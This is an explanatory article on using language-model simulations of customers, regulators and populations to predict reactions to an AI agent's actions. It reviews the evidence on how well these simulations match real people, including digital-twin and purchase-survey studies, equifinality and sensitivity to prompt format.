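# Simulated Stakeholders: Predicting How People and Services React to an AI System's Actions, and How Far the Predictions Can Be Trusted

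## What simulated stakeholders are and how they are used

A simulated stakeholder is a program that produces the reaction its builders expect from a particular person, organisation or online service. A stakeholder here is anyone or anything that an action affects and that may respond to it, such as the recipient of an email, a customer, a regulator or a payment system. Developers of AI systems use simulated stakeholders to test an action before it affects real ones. The program is now usually a language model (an AI model trained to predict text) instructed to answer as a described person would.

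Live tests give better evidence than simulations about an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions). But they are expensive and expose real people to unchecked behaviour, as Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues point out in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026). If an agent insults a simulated customer, the business doesn't lose a real one, but the test is informative only to the extent that a real customer would have reacted the same way.

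### Terms

A persona is the description of a person that a language model receives before it plays that person. It may be a line of demographics, a purchase history or an interview transcript. When the data come from one real, identifiable person, the simulation is called a digital twin. A user simulator plays the customer in conversations with an AI agent under test. With a tool simulator, the agent sends a request to what looks like a booking site or a bank, but a model answers instead of the real service.

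Stakeholders also affect one another, as when one customer's public complaint prompts fifty more. Researchers represent this with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many agents, each with its own rules or model, act and respond to one another. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) defines the approach as the study of large-scale patterns that emerge from interactions between agents, which can represent individuals, groups or organisations.

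Fidelity is how closely simulated reactions match those of the people or services they represent, for a stated purpose. The definition includes the purpose because a simulator can be good for one purpose and poor for another. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measure three things separately: whether tests with simulated users put competing agents in the same order as a reference ranking, whether the simulated users as a group behave like the real ones, and whether each simulated user keeps the goals, constraints and manner of the person it represents. They ran six simulators on 351 real sessions and found that one simulator best reproduced the ranking of agents, while a different one stayed closest to the users.

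Fidelity also differs from realism, which is how hard it is to tell simulated material from real material. Zhou and colleagues observe that a simulated user may sound entirely natural while approving broken work. Testing fidelity requires validation, which means comparing simulated reactions with real ones that were not used to build the simulation.

### From proposed action to decision

For example, an AI agent working for an online shop might have to tell 10,000 customers that their deliveries will be late.

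The agent begins by proposing actions. It could send each customer a voucher, which costs the shop £2, and deal with complaints as they come in, at £30 each. Or it could automatically refund part of the price, which costs £4 per customer, and we assume nobody would then complain.

Next, the agent or its developers build a model of each stakeholder. Here the stakeholders include the customers, the payment service and the consumer regulator. 10,000 refunds in ten minutes might exceed one of the payment service's limits or trigger a fraud check, and the regulator might ask whether a voucher is an adequate remedy. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to model a stakeholder. It can be an agent with its own possible actions, its own partial view of events and its own aims. If it makes no active choices, it can be part of the rules by which the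 simulated world changes. In this case, a probability of complaining may be enough to model the customers, but the regulator should be modelled as an agent because it can request records, wait and open an inquiry.

The system then runs each proposed action against the models many times, because the same customer description can produce different reactions on different runs. It scores the reactions by the harm or benefit they would bring. It then acts on the best option, revises the options (for example, by making a message more apologetic) and runs them again, or asks a person to decide. Asking a person makes most sense when the scores are close or the action is hard to undo.

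The choice can be stated exactly. Let a be an action, r a reaction, and U(a, r) the value to the operator of taking a and meeting with r. Let q(r|a) be the probability that the simulator produces r in response to a. The system picks the action with the highest value of

Σᵣ q(r|a) U(a, r)

which is the average score of the action over its simulated reactions. What the operator actually gets, on average, is

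Σᵣ p(r|a) U(a, r)

where p(r|a) is the probability that the real stakeholders react with r. The fidelity problem is the difference between q and p. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) draws the same line between the real and the simulated value of a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and its term for the policy with the highest simulated value is the "simulator-optimal policy". Nothing in that name implies that the policy is best in the world.

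In the shop's case, U is −£32 for a voucher followed by a complaint, −£2 for a voucher without one, and −£4 for a refund. If 4% of simulated customers complain, a voucher costs £2 + 0.04 × £30 = £3.20 on average, less than the £4 refund, so the agent sends vouchers. If 12% of the real customers complain, a voucher costs £5.60 on average, and the shop pays £56,000 in total when refunds would have cost £40,000. The two options cost the same when 2 + 30c = 4, which gives a complaint rate c of about 6.7%.

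The simulator's estimate therefore only has to fall on the correct side of 6.7%. If the real rate had been 6%, the simulated 4% would have been a third too low, but the voucher would still have been the cheaper choice.

Running more simulations would not have corrected the shop's estimate. The random error on the 4% figure is about 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 simulated customers and 0.02 with a million, but the true figure is 12%. This gap is a systematic error, meaning that it is consistently in one direction and does not shrink as the number of simulated reactions grows.

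Including the regulator makes the decision harder. Suppose an inquiry would cost the shop £500,000. At a 1% chance of an inquiry, the voucher's simulated cost rises by 50p per customer to £3.70, and it is still the best option. At 2%, the cost is £4.20 and it no longer is. The decision now depends on whether the chance of an inquiry is 1% or 2%, and because inquiries are rare, the shop's own records are unlikely to settle that.

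Many reactions are whole conversations, in which errors can build up. Tennenholtz and colleagues measure fidelity by dividing the probability of an entire conversation with real users by its probability under the simulator. A perfect simulator gives a ratio of 1 for every conversation. If the simulator is steered only by traits the user had before the conversation, the ratio is the product of one factor per turn. If each factor is 1.1, a ten-turn conversation is about 2.6 times as likely in reality as in the simulation.

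### Four ways to build the stakeholder

The oldest source of the probabilities q is a set of fixed rules. In the agenda-based user simulator of 2007, which *MUSE* (2026) treats as the most prominent of the type, handwritten rules manage a stack of the user's goals. If the system asks for a travel date, the simulated user supplies one and moves on to the next item. Somebody who knows the domain well has to take the time to write the rules, and each new domain needs a new set. The simulator is stable, reproducible and cheap to run, though *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) adds that such simulators have little linguistic variety and break easily on open-ended requests. Rules might well be enough to simulate the payment service in the example, but they are a poor fit for an annoyed customer.

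Statistical models replace the expert's judgement with counts from records. Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini introduced the simplest version in 1997. It estimates P(user action | last system action) from a log of past dialogues. Because it retains only the last turn, the simulated user can contradict itself. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a caller who is flying from New York and, one question later, flying to New York. Later models added an explicit goal and a crude memory, but they still needed data. One group in the survey worked with on the order of 10⁸⁷ possible dialogue states, when the available collections held around a thousand annotated dialogues. The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it has never sent vouchers, it has no record of how people respond to them.

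Prompted language models are popular largely because they need no such record. A model is given a persona, an account of the situation and an instruction to respond in character, and it draws on whatever its training text contained about people in similar positions. Developers can also combine prompts with records. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), a language model plays the owner of a mailbox and decides whether to reply, start a new message or do nothing. The prompt tells it to ignore the kinds of email that the real owner ignores. The timing comes from a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, fitted to the owner's past sending. Doing nothing is an easy option to forget, though it is probably the most common real reaction to most messages.

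*MUSE* cites recent findings that prompting alone is not enough, the argument being that models tuned to be helpful assistants differ fundamentally from human users. The fourth way is therefore to train the language model further on what real people said and did. This requires many transcripts, computing power and some care about what the transcripts record. Tennenholtz and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. An old shopping agent recommended two items equally often, a good one that 80% of users bought and a poor one that 20% bought. A simulator trained on those logs, with each conversation labelled afterwards by whether it ended in a purchase, learns an overall success rate of 50%. If a new agent always recommends the good item, real users would buy 80% of the time, but the simulator still predicts 50% because the labels depended on what the old agent recommended. One remedy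 they propose is to train only on facts fixed before the conversation began, such as the user's initial request.

### Three uses

The most established use is testing an AI agent before release. Older tests asked a model a single question and marked the answer, but an agent that books flights or edits documents needs someone to set it a goal, answer its questions and object to its mistakes. Zhou and colleagues use a program to extract a profile from a real session, covering the user's goal, conditions and manner, and when they would have stopped. The simulated user opens with the real user's first message and files, then responds to whatever the new agent does, for up to 30 turns. The old transcript cannot serve as an answer key after the opening, because the new agent will have done different work. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses a robotics term, the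 "Sim2Real gap", for the risk that behaviour in simulation differs from behaviour in reality.

The tests can also cover stakeholders who change their minds. Masters and colleagues built a simulator of office projects in which a simulated client can answer questions and change its priorities partway through. They tested manager agents based on GPT-5, a 2025 language model, on 20 of these projects. An agent that assigned every task at the start reached more of the goals than one that reasoned step by step (scores of 0.50 and 0.31), but it followed the constraints less closely. A developer could learn of this trade-off without involving real clients, provided the simulated client and workers were realistic in the ways that affect it.

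A more recent idea is to simulate an action's consequences while the agent is working, just before it acts. He and Lim (2026), in *From Control to Foresight*, call this simulation-in-the-loop collaboration. At present, a person supervising an agent typically sees one proposed step and approves or corrects it. He and Lim want the agent to show several possible futures first, with the risks and costs of each. In their example, a traveller has a one-hour connection. The agent's preferred flight has a 30% risk of delay, a later one costs $50 more and has no risk of delay, and a third option goes to an airport the traveller had not considered. On these figures, the later flight is worth the extra $50 if a delay would cost the traveller more than about $167. If the true risk were 10%, that threshold would be $500, so the right choice can depend on how accurate the risk estimate is.

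Here, unlike in the formula above, a person chooses. He and Lim distinguish simulation from planning, which seeks the best path; their simulations are meant to help a person see the alternatives. Designers must still decide how far ahead to look, how many futures to show and in how much detail. Running actual code is informative but slow, while a quick sketch by a language model may leave out something critical. He and Lim also warn that language models' simulations can invent facts, omit dependencies and be too optimistic. Their perspective paper illustrates the idea with a scenario, but whether people decide better with such previews remains to be tested.

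Governments and companies can also try out a policy or a service on a simulated population. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes an agent-based model for emergency preparedness in which a language model decides what each agent does, such as pass a message on or evacuate. Each agent has a persona and a history of decisions. A script releases news of the emergency in rounds, and the agents act in each round. Messages reach a random 70% of the agents, who take them into account in the next round. That 70% is a setting, so a result about how fast a warning spreads depends partly on it and partly on the personas.

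### History

Agent-based models, whose agents follow explicit rules, became prominent in the 1990s. Anyone could inspect these rules and change one to see the effect, but validating the models against real societies proved difficult. Dialogue researchers turned to simulation because they wanted telephone booking systems to learn by trial and error, which took far more conversations than real callers could supply. In the procedure that Schatzmann and colleagues surveyed in 2006, researchers train a user model on recorded dialogues, then let the booking system practise against it. On unseen dialogues, the better user models scored around 35% on both precision and recall, meaning that roughly a third of the simulated actions matched the real caller's and roughly a third of the real caller's actions appeared in the simulation. The survey concedes that this measure penalises replies that a caller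 could reasonably have given but didn't. More worryingly, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues at the same laboratory noted in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* that researchers rarely tested the learned strategies on real users.

Language models brought the two traditions together. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) placed 25 agents in a small simulated town. Each had a paragraph of biography, a running record of its experiences, and routines for drawing conclusions from that record and planning the day. The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, word of it spread to twelve others, and five of them came. Four of those who stayed away had expressed interest when asked but made no plan to go. The formal test measured how believable the agents were, and there was no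 real town to compare them with. In that test, 100 people ranked interview answers, and they ranked the full system's answers above those that crowdworkers wrote in character. Park and colleagues also noticed that the agents were too polite and too cooperative. Zhou and colleagues still list this among the reported failures of user simulators in 2026. Park and colleagues advised that such agents should never replace real human input in design studies, but the approach spread. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* reviewed 22 papers in 2025, and 20 of them used language models in building the simulation, mostly to run the agents. By then researchers had also begun to check simulated people against real ones, most prominently in a study of about 1,000 individuals.

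## The case for simulating people's reactions

A shop that wants to know how customers will react to a message can ask them, test the message on a few, or guess. The first two take time and money, so someone usually guesses. Advocates of simulation argue that simulated customers should be judged against that guess, and that they are useful if they predict reactions better, even when they are much less accurate than a survey.

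The stakes are higher when a mistake is hard to undo. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's HAI institute, presents simulated people as a way to ask "what if" questions, such as how the public would react to a new health message or an economic shock. A health ministry can't recall a message that has frightened people away from a vaccine, so it helps to test a draft on simulated people first and rewrite it if it frightens them.

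Simulation also lets a business compare many more alternatives. Suppose the shop with 10,000 late deliveries has 50 possible wordings of its apology. To measure a complaint rate of about 4% to within one percentage point, it needs roughly 1,500 customers per wording, or 75,000 in total. It would run out of customers after six or seven wordings. It could instead try all 50 on simulated customers and test the best two on real ones.

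The evidence for the case consists mostly of comparisons between simulated and real reactions.

### Early results, and whether the models had seen the answers

The idea of using a language model as a survey sample dates from 2022, when *Out of One, Many*, by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, described people to a model by their demographic attributes and treated its answers as those of a simulated sample. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) made a similar proposal for economics. Economists have long reasoned about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary and perfectly rational person, by giving him a budget, information and preferences and working out what he would do. Horton and colleagues give the same things to a language model, which they call *Homo silicus*, and observe what it does. They re-ran several published experiments and got results that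 were qualitatively similar to the originals. That is encouraging, but the shop needs to know whether complaints will be above or below 6.7%, and a qualitative match isn't precise enough for that. Horton, Filippas and Manning all have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company in this field.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested the idea on 70 survey experiments with nationally representative US samples, covering 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. In a typical experiment, one group reads a message, another group reads a different one or none, and both answer the same question. The effect is the difference between the two average answers. The researchers had GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, answer as a sample of Americans in each condition, and calculated the predicted effects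 the same way. These correlated with the real effects at r = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Of all the early results, this one best supports the argument about guesswork, because the researchers scored the human guesses too.

Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be wrong about their size. If three messages really shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and the simulator predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is 1. Someone using these predictions would choose the best message but overestimate its benefit threefold when deciding whether it is worth its cost.

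A more basic worry is that GPT-4's training text may include the papers that reported these results. If so, the model may have recalled the findings instead of predicting them. To guard against this, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) altered the details of three of the four classic experiments it ran on language models. The largest model still reproduced the human findings in three of the four experiments, but a famous experiment may remain recognisable even with its details changed.

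Unpublished experiments give a better test, since a model cannot have been trained on results that nobody has released. Hewitt and colleagues report that accuracy remained high on the unpublished studies in their archive, so GPT-4 was not just repeating published results. It may still have predicted the new experiments from their resemblance to old ones. That is a legitimate way to predict, but it means the result gives less assurance about an action unlike anything researchers have studied.

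### The 1,000-person study

These experiments concern averages over large groups. Whether a model can predict one person's answers is a harder question. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known attempt to answer it, using digital twins of 1,052 US adults.

A recruitment firm found the participants through an online panel, with quotas for characteristics such as age, race, region and education. The sample matched the population well, but only 2.3% of the participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%. Each person received $60 to spend two hours talking to an AI interviewer and then complete a set of surveys, games and experiments. Two weeks later they received another $30 to repeat everything except the interview.

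The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for an earlier project. The questions began with the participant's life story and moved on to subjects such as race and policing. After each answer, a language model could add a follow-up question, and it added about 82 in an average interview. Participants spoke about 6,500 words each. Park and colleagues chose an existing script so that they could not tailor the interview to the tests, even by accident.

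All the twins use the same language model, originally GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. To question a twin, the researchers put the person's entire interview transcript in the prompt and instruct the model to imitate that person. If an experiment has several steps, the prompt also lists what the twin has already seen and done.

There were four tests:

- 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances
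- a 44-item personality questionnaire
- five economic games, such as deciding how much of $5 to share with a stranger, in which participants could win real money
- five published experiments with treatment and control groups

The famous 85% comes from the General Social Survey. The twins chose the same answer as the real person 68.85% of the time, or on about 122 of the 177 questions. But people don't always agree with themselves. When the participants took the survey again, they repeated their own earlier answers only 81.25% of the time, or on about 144 questions. Park and colleagues divide the first figure by the second:

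0.6885 / 0.8125 = 0.85

This is called normalised accuracy. A value of 1 means the twin predicts a person's answers as accurately as the person repeats them two weeks later.

A twin misses about 55 of the 177 questions. The Decoder, a technology news site, mistakenly reported the 85% figure as the share of questions a twin gets right, which would mean about 27 misses.

The division is reasonable because a twin shouldn't be faulted for missing an answer that the person gave on a whim, but the resulting score can exceed 1. If someone answers a question at random, "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, two of their answers agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A twin that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.8 / 0.68, or about 1.18. A score of 0.85 may therefore be further from the best achievable score than it seems.

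By the researchers' later calculation, random guessing would be right about 35% of the time, which is already a normalised accuracy of 0.43. Twins given only demographic background scored 0.71. The interview added 14 points, or roughly 19 more correct answers out of 177. Whether that gain justifies a two-hour interview depends on the use. A much shorter interview might do nearly as well. In a sample of 100 people, deleting a random 80% of the transcript lowered the score only from 0.81 to 0.79.

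The original results on the other tests varied more. The correlation between twins and people, divided by people's correlation with themselves, was 0.80 for personality and 0.66 for the games. The participants and the twins reproduced the published findings in the same four of the five experiments, and the effect sizes in the two groups correlated at 0.98.

### What later work found

The survey result has held up since Park and colleagues revised the study, now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and reran it with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. They also removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to what the interview had already covered. One later version gives a normalised accuracy of 83% for twins with interviews, 82% for twins with the person's other survey answers, 86% for twins with both and 74% for twins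 with demographics alone. The accuracy with interviews barely changed, but its advantage over demographics alone shrank from 14 points to 9.

The result for experiments has not held up as well. The researchers found that their script had divided the effect in one experiment by the wrong quantity, making it about 23 times too large for both people and twins. This outlier produced a near-perfect correlation across the five experiments almost by itself. The corrected correlation for the GPT-4o twins is 0.68, but with only five experiments, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.50 to 0.98, so the data are compatible with no relationship. The twins' effects were also typically 3.3 times as large as the participants'.

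The games figure of 0.66 also needs qualifying, because it comes from comparing each person's choices across the five games with those of their twin. A twin can score well on this measure by choosing larger amounts in the games where nearly everybody does. Within individual games, the average correlation between people's generosity and that of their GPT-4o twins is 0.09. This second figure is more relevant to an operator who wants to know which customers will react badly.

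Park and colleagues now write that their findings do not establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones, and that anyone who needs the size of an effect should check that the simulation gets it right. I think this leaves proponents with a solid result about the attitudes people state in surveys, and a much weaker one about what people do when money is involved.

### Predicting what shoppers say they will buy

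Much market research collects stated attitudes. Before a company manufactures a new toothpaste, it shows the idea to a panel of consumers and asks how likely they would be to buy it, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 57 such surveys of personal care products. They work for Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs. Each survey had 150 to 400 US respondents, 9,300 in total. The researchers showed the same product ideas to GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and told the models to answer as a consumer of a given age, income and so on.

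When asked for a number, the models usually gave a 3, while most real respondents chose 4 or 5. So the researchers asked for a short written reaction instead and converted it into a rating.

The conversion uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The researchers wrote five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. A program measures how similar the written reaction is to each statement and gives each rating a probability in proportion to that similarity. For example, the invented reaction "I'd probably try it if it were on offer" might come out as 5% for a rating of 1, 10% for 2, 25% for 3, 40% for 4 and 20% for 5, which averages 3.6. The spread of ratings reflects the hesitation in the sentence, which would be lost if the model were asked directly for a single rating. The researchers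 averaged the results over six sets of reference statements to make them depend less on the exact wording.

Changing only the way GPT-4o was asked raised the similarity between the simulated and real distributions of ratings from 0.26 to 0.88. This similarity is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so 1 is a perfect match.

The study's other main figure, 90% of human test–retest reliability, is a ratio like Park's 85%. The 57 products had very similar average ratings, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so even two panels of real people would rank them somewhat differently. To measure this, Maier and colleagues repeatedly split each panel into two random halves and correlated the products' average ratings between the halves, rather than having anyone take the same survey twice. They treated this correlation as a ceiling and divided the correlation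 between simulated and real ratings by it. If the halves correlated at 0.7, for instance, a score of 90% would mean a correlation of 0.63 between simulated and real panels.

One side experiment shows why both measures are necessary. When the researchers removed the demographic details from Gemini's prompt, the distribution of ratings matched the real one even better, at 0.91, but the score for ranking the products fell from 92% to 50%. The simulated panel's ratings closely resembled consumers' ratings overall, but the panel was poor at its main task of telling promising products from weak ones.

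Proponents can also point out that the language model scored 88% for ranking with no survey data to learn from, while a conventional machine-learning model, trained on half of the surveys and tested on the other half, scored 65%. This matters for new products and actions, which have few or no records to train a conventional model on.

However, the surveys recorded what people said they would buy. No one paid for anything, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that such answers suffer from positivity and other biases. A simulator that matches the answers exactly will also reproduce their biases. If 60% of a panel say they would buy a toothpaste and 10% later do, a perfect simulated panel will still predict 60%. A company that already relies on these surveys may only want a cheaper version, but an AI agent deciding what to send to customers needs to know what they will do.

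### Simulated people as a business

Companies already pay for simulated reactions. Aaru sells predictions from simulated populations, and Simile, which Park and two of his co-authors founded, sells what it calls "agentic twins" of consumers. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million. Its customers include the consultancy Deloitte, the finance app Wealthfront and the pharmacy chain CVS, which used 400,000 twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile claims an accuracy of 85–99%, but that range is hard to interpret without knowing the questions and the scoring method. In the 1,000-person study, for example, 68.85% and 85% describe the same performance. That study's design, data collection and first analyses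 predate the company, but its revisions came after the founding. Simile's funding and customers are evidence of demand, and firms may well find the service useful, but they aren't evidence of how often the twins are right.

### Whether the known problems can be solved

Proponents don't deny that simulated people have systematic faults. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, identify five challenges and argue that all of them are tractable. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) summarises the five as follows:

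- too little diversity among the simulated people
- systematic bias in the results
- sycophancy, or answers that please the user
- "alienation", where the output looks accurate but doesn't reflect the social process behind real behaviour
- poor generalisation to new settings

Anthis and colleagues argue, in part, that it would be premature to treat today's faults as permanent, because language models are improving quickly and researchers have only begun to adapt them to this task. They accept that future progress is very uncertain.

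Some of the evidence supports them. The product surveys suggest that at least part of the missing diversity came from how researchers asked the question. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models further on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies not included in the training data, their best model's predictions were 36% better aligned with the human responses. Improvement on new studies matters most, but these were still social science experiments, which differ from situations such as an angry customer replying to a refund offer.

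Alienation looks to me like the hardest of the five to fix. A simulator that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons can pass every comparison with existing data, and its builders will only find out when circumstances change. Better scores on those comparisons are therefore weak evidence that the problem has been fixed.

In July 2025, Stanford (2025) reported that Anthis thought another year of work could bring substantial improvements. More than a year later, the results are mixed. In the revised 1,000-person study, Park and colleagues found that richer information about each person reduced several distortions, but the twins still played the economic games far more rationally than people do. They suggest adding records of what people do, such as their everyday computer use, or training models specifically on human behaviour.

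## The case against trusting simulated reactions

Sceptics argue that researchers have seldom validated simulations of whole groups, that results change with choices that shouldn't matter, and that a simulated answer is inferred from old data, so we learn nothing new about anybody from it. Better language models may remove some of the faults in simulated people, but they wouldn't by themselves answer these objections.

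### Little validation, and much of it weak

In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed agent-based models whose agents run on language models. They searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, in March 2025 and found 209 candidates, then looked for more in the reference lists of the relevant ones. They kept the 35 studies that had several agents that affected one another and that aimed to reproduce human social behaviour.

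Of these, 15 relied entirely on subjective checks, and 22 used them as their main method. In some studies, people rated how believable the agents were or tried to tell simulated conversations from real ones. In others, a language model did the rating. Some teams pointed to a familiar pattern in their results, such as an echo chamber, where people mostly hear from those who agree with them. About half of the studies included some more objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models. But most studies relied on a single run, even though a language model's output can vary between runs.

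Believability is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate, because untrained people are bad at spotting AI text. Simulated conversations can fool them even when a statistical comparison shows that the agents write longer, more polite messages than people do. Language models are also questionable judges, since they tend to favour their own output.

Believability may also be irrelevant to the simulation's purpose. Suppose a team simulates a social network to test a new way of ranking posts. The result depends on which users share which posts after seeing them, so the simulation could match users' writing style exactly and still mispredict the effect of the new ranking.

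When a simulation reproduces a familiar pattern, the model may again be repeating published research. The simulation can also get the strength of the pattern wrong. The review covers a simulation of Reddit by Yang and colleagues that reproduced the herd effect, in which early likes or dislikes sway later readers, but the effect was stronger among the agents than among people. If the shop's simulated customers had the same fault, the shop would overestimate how many more complaints one public complaint would set off.

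The review is limited because one person did all the classifying and the search is now 18 months old. More importantly, Larooij and Törnberg left out simulated survey respondents and agents that don't interact, including the digital twins in the 1,000-person study. So proponents can fairly reply that their best-known results come from work that did compare simulated people with real ones. That reply holds for survey answers and for single reactions like those in the tests, but not for simulations in which stakeholders influence one another.

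Proponents also reply that expert judgement is just as unchecked. This is a good point when someone has scored both, as Hewitt and colleagues did when they found GPT-4 at least as accurate as human forecasters. Without such a comparison, the experts' mistakes are not evidence that the simulator is more accurate.

### Many models, one pattern

Even a good match with real data can mislead, because these simulations inherit a problem from older agent-based models called equifinality. *Addressing equifinality in agent-based modeling* (2024) describes it as different sets of parameters fitting the observed data equally well. More broadly, many different rules can produce the same overall pattern, so a match doesn't show which rule produced the pattern in the real data.

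Suppose 400 of the shop's 10,000 customers complained after its last delay. One simulation gives every customer a 4% chance of complaining, whatever the others do. In another, only 1% complain unprompted, but each of those 100 complaints appears on the shop's public page and prompts three more. Both simulations produce 400 complaints. But if the shop moves complaints to a private form, the first simulation still predicts 400, while the second predicts 100. The shop can't choose between them from the old total alone.

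The same difficulty affects one of the most famous agent-based models, Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Its simulated neighbourhoods separate because of residents' preferences about their neighbours. Larooij and Törnberg point out that the model leaves out explanations such as structural racism and redlining (denying loans to people in certain districts). A model of redlining could produce an equally segregated map, but a city relying on that model would adopt different remedies.

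When the rules are handwritten, researchers can at least inspect and change them. They can also look for further evidence that a rule is right. If complaints prompt other complaints, for example, they should arrive in bursts after public posts. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) lists validation methods that earlier modellers used, including pattern-oriented modelling, which compares a simulation with several real patterns at once.

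A language model makes the problem worse because its decision rule is somewhere in its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Researchers can still look for bursts of complaints, but they can't read the rule or cleanly remove it.

Researchers could justify trust in older models by matching them carefully to data or, like Schelling, by keeping them so simple that anyone could follow the reasoning. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that simulations with language models can yet be trusted on either basis. They suggest that such simulations may be most useful early in research, for trying out ideas.

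*Double Edged Rejoinder* (2016), a blog post on the philosophy of simulation, calls the fear of equifinality overstated. Its example is a scientist who builds a model to check whether a minimum wage causes unemployment. She has to decide how many firms there are, how workers find jobs and much else, so she could build many equally valid models, many of which give the same answer. If they all give the same answer about the action under consideration, she doesn't need to know which model is right. The shop is in that position if the same option comes out best in both of its simulations. But the simulations give different results for the private form. More generally, equifinality is most serious for actions that change how stakeholders affect one another.

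### Results that depend on arbitrary choices

Simulations also involve choices that have no counterpart in the real world, such as whether to write a customer's persona in paragraphs or bullet points. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such choices matter.

Their main experiment uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Two copies of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, played ten-round games against each other, 30 for each condition. The persona described a strategic player who wanted to maximise its own points. The researchers wrote it as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, all with the same meaning. The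 cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the paragraph.

The team repeated the test in a follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. The researchers also varied how they described the game (for example, by giving it a moral tone) and how they presented the history of earlier rounds. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each choice produced.

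| Choice varied | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Presentation of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The differences between persona formats are statistically significant for all four models, but those between history formats are significant only for GPT-5.2. A developer who tested only DeepSeek V3.2 might reasonably have concluded that format hardly matters.

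Interaction can increase the effect. Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents with fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, and by 75 points against a copy of itself. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude and Gemini, but reduced it for DeepSeek.

The team also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation. In the position paper, GPT-5.2's agents interacted slightly more with like-minded agents when each saw ten recommended posts instead of five. Changing how often agents became active, or how much they remembered, made no significant difference. In the follow-up, how often agents became active made a significant difference for GPT-5.2, but the number of posts didn't. So the design choices that matter in one set of experiments may not be the ones that matter in the next.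 The order in which agents act might matter too, but the researchers randomised it in the game and didn't measure its effect.

No people played these games, so we can't tell from the results whether 98% or 23% is closer to human behaviour. Someone could have published either figure in good faith. With this much freedom, a team can also keep adjusting a simulation until the results look sensible. *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on an academic statistics blog, makes a related point about reading too much into noise. It still treats predicting behaviour as valuable enough to justify working out a rigorous method.

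#### The proposed audit

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers audit a simulation before they draw conclusions from it. Their checklist, TRAILS, separates two kinds of change. Design changes alter the simulated system, for instance by using another model, giving agents a longer memory or connecting them differently. Representation changes alter only how the system is presented to the model, for instance by rewording instructions or renaming an agent.

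The researchers first state their claim and what results would preserve it. They then make the changes, report what happened and classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. The audit can be modest for claims that only suggest ideas for further study, but must be most demanding for claims about what a policy would do.

The shop might claim that fewer than 6.7% of customers who receive a voucher will complain. To test this, its developers would write the personas in several formats, reword the instructions and try other models. If the simulated complaint rate stayed between 3% and 6%, the claim would hold, even though the highest rate was double the lowest. If the rate rose to 9% when the personas were written as tables, the claim would be sensitive to implementation and the shop shouldn't rely on it. If the rate exceeded 6.7% only for parcels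 more than a week late, the claim would still hold for other parcels.

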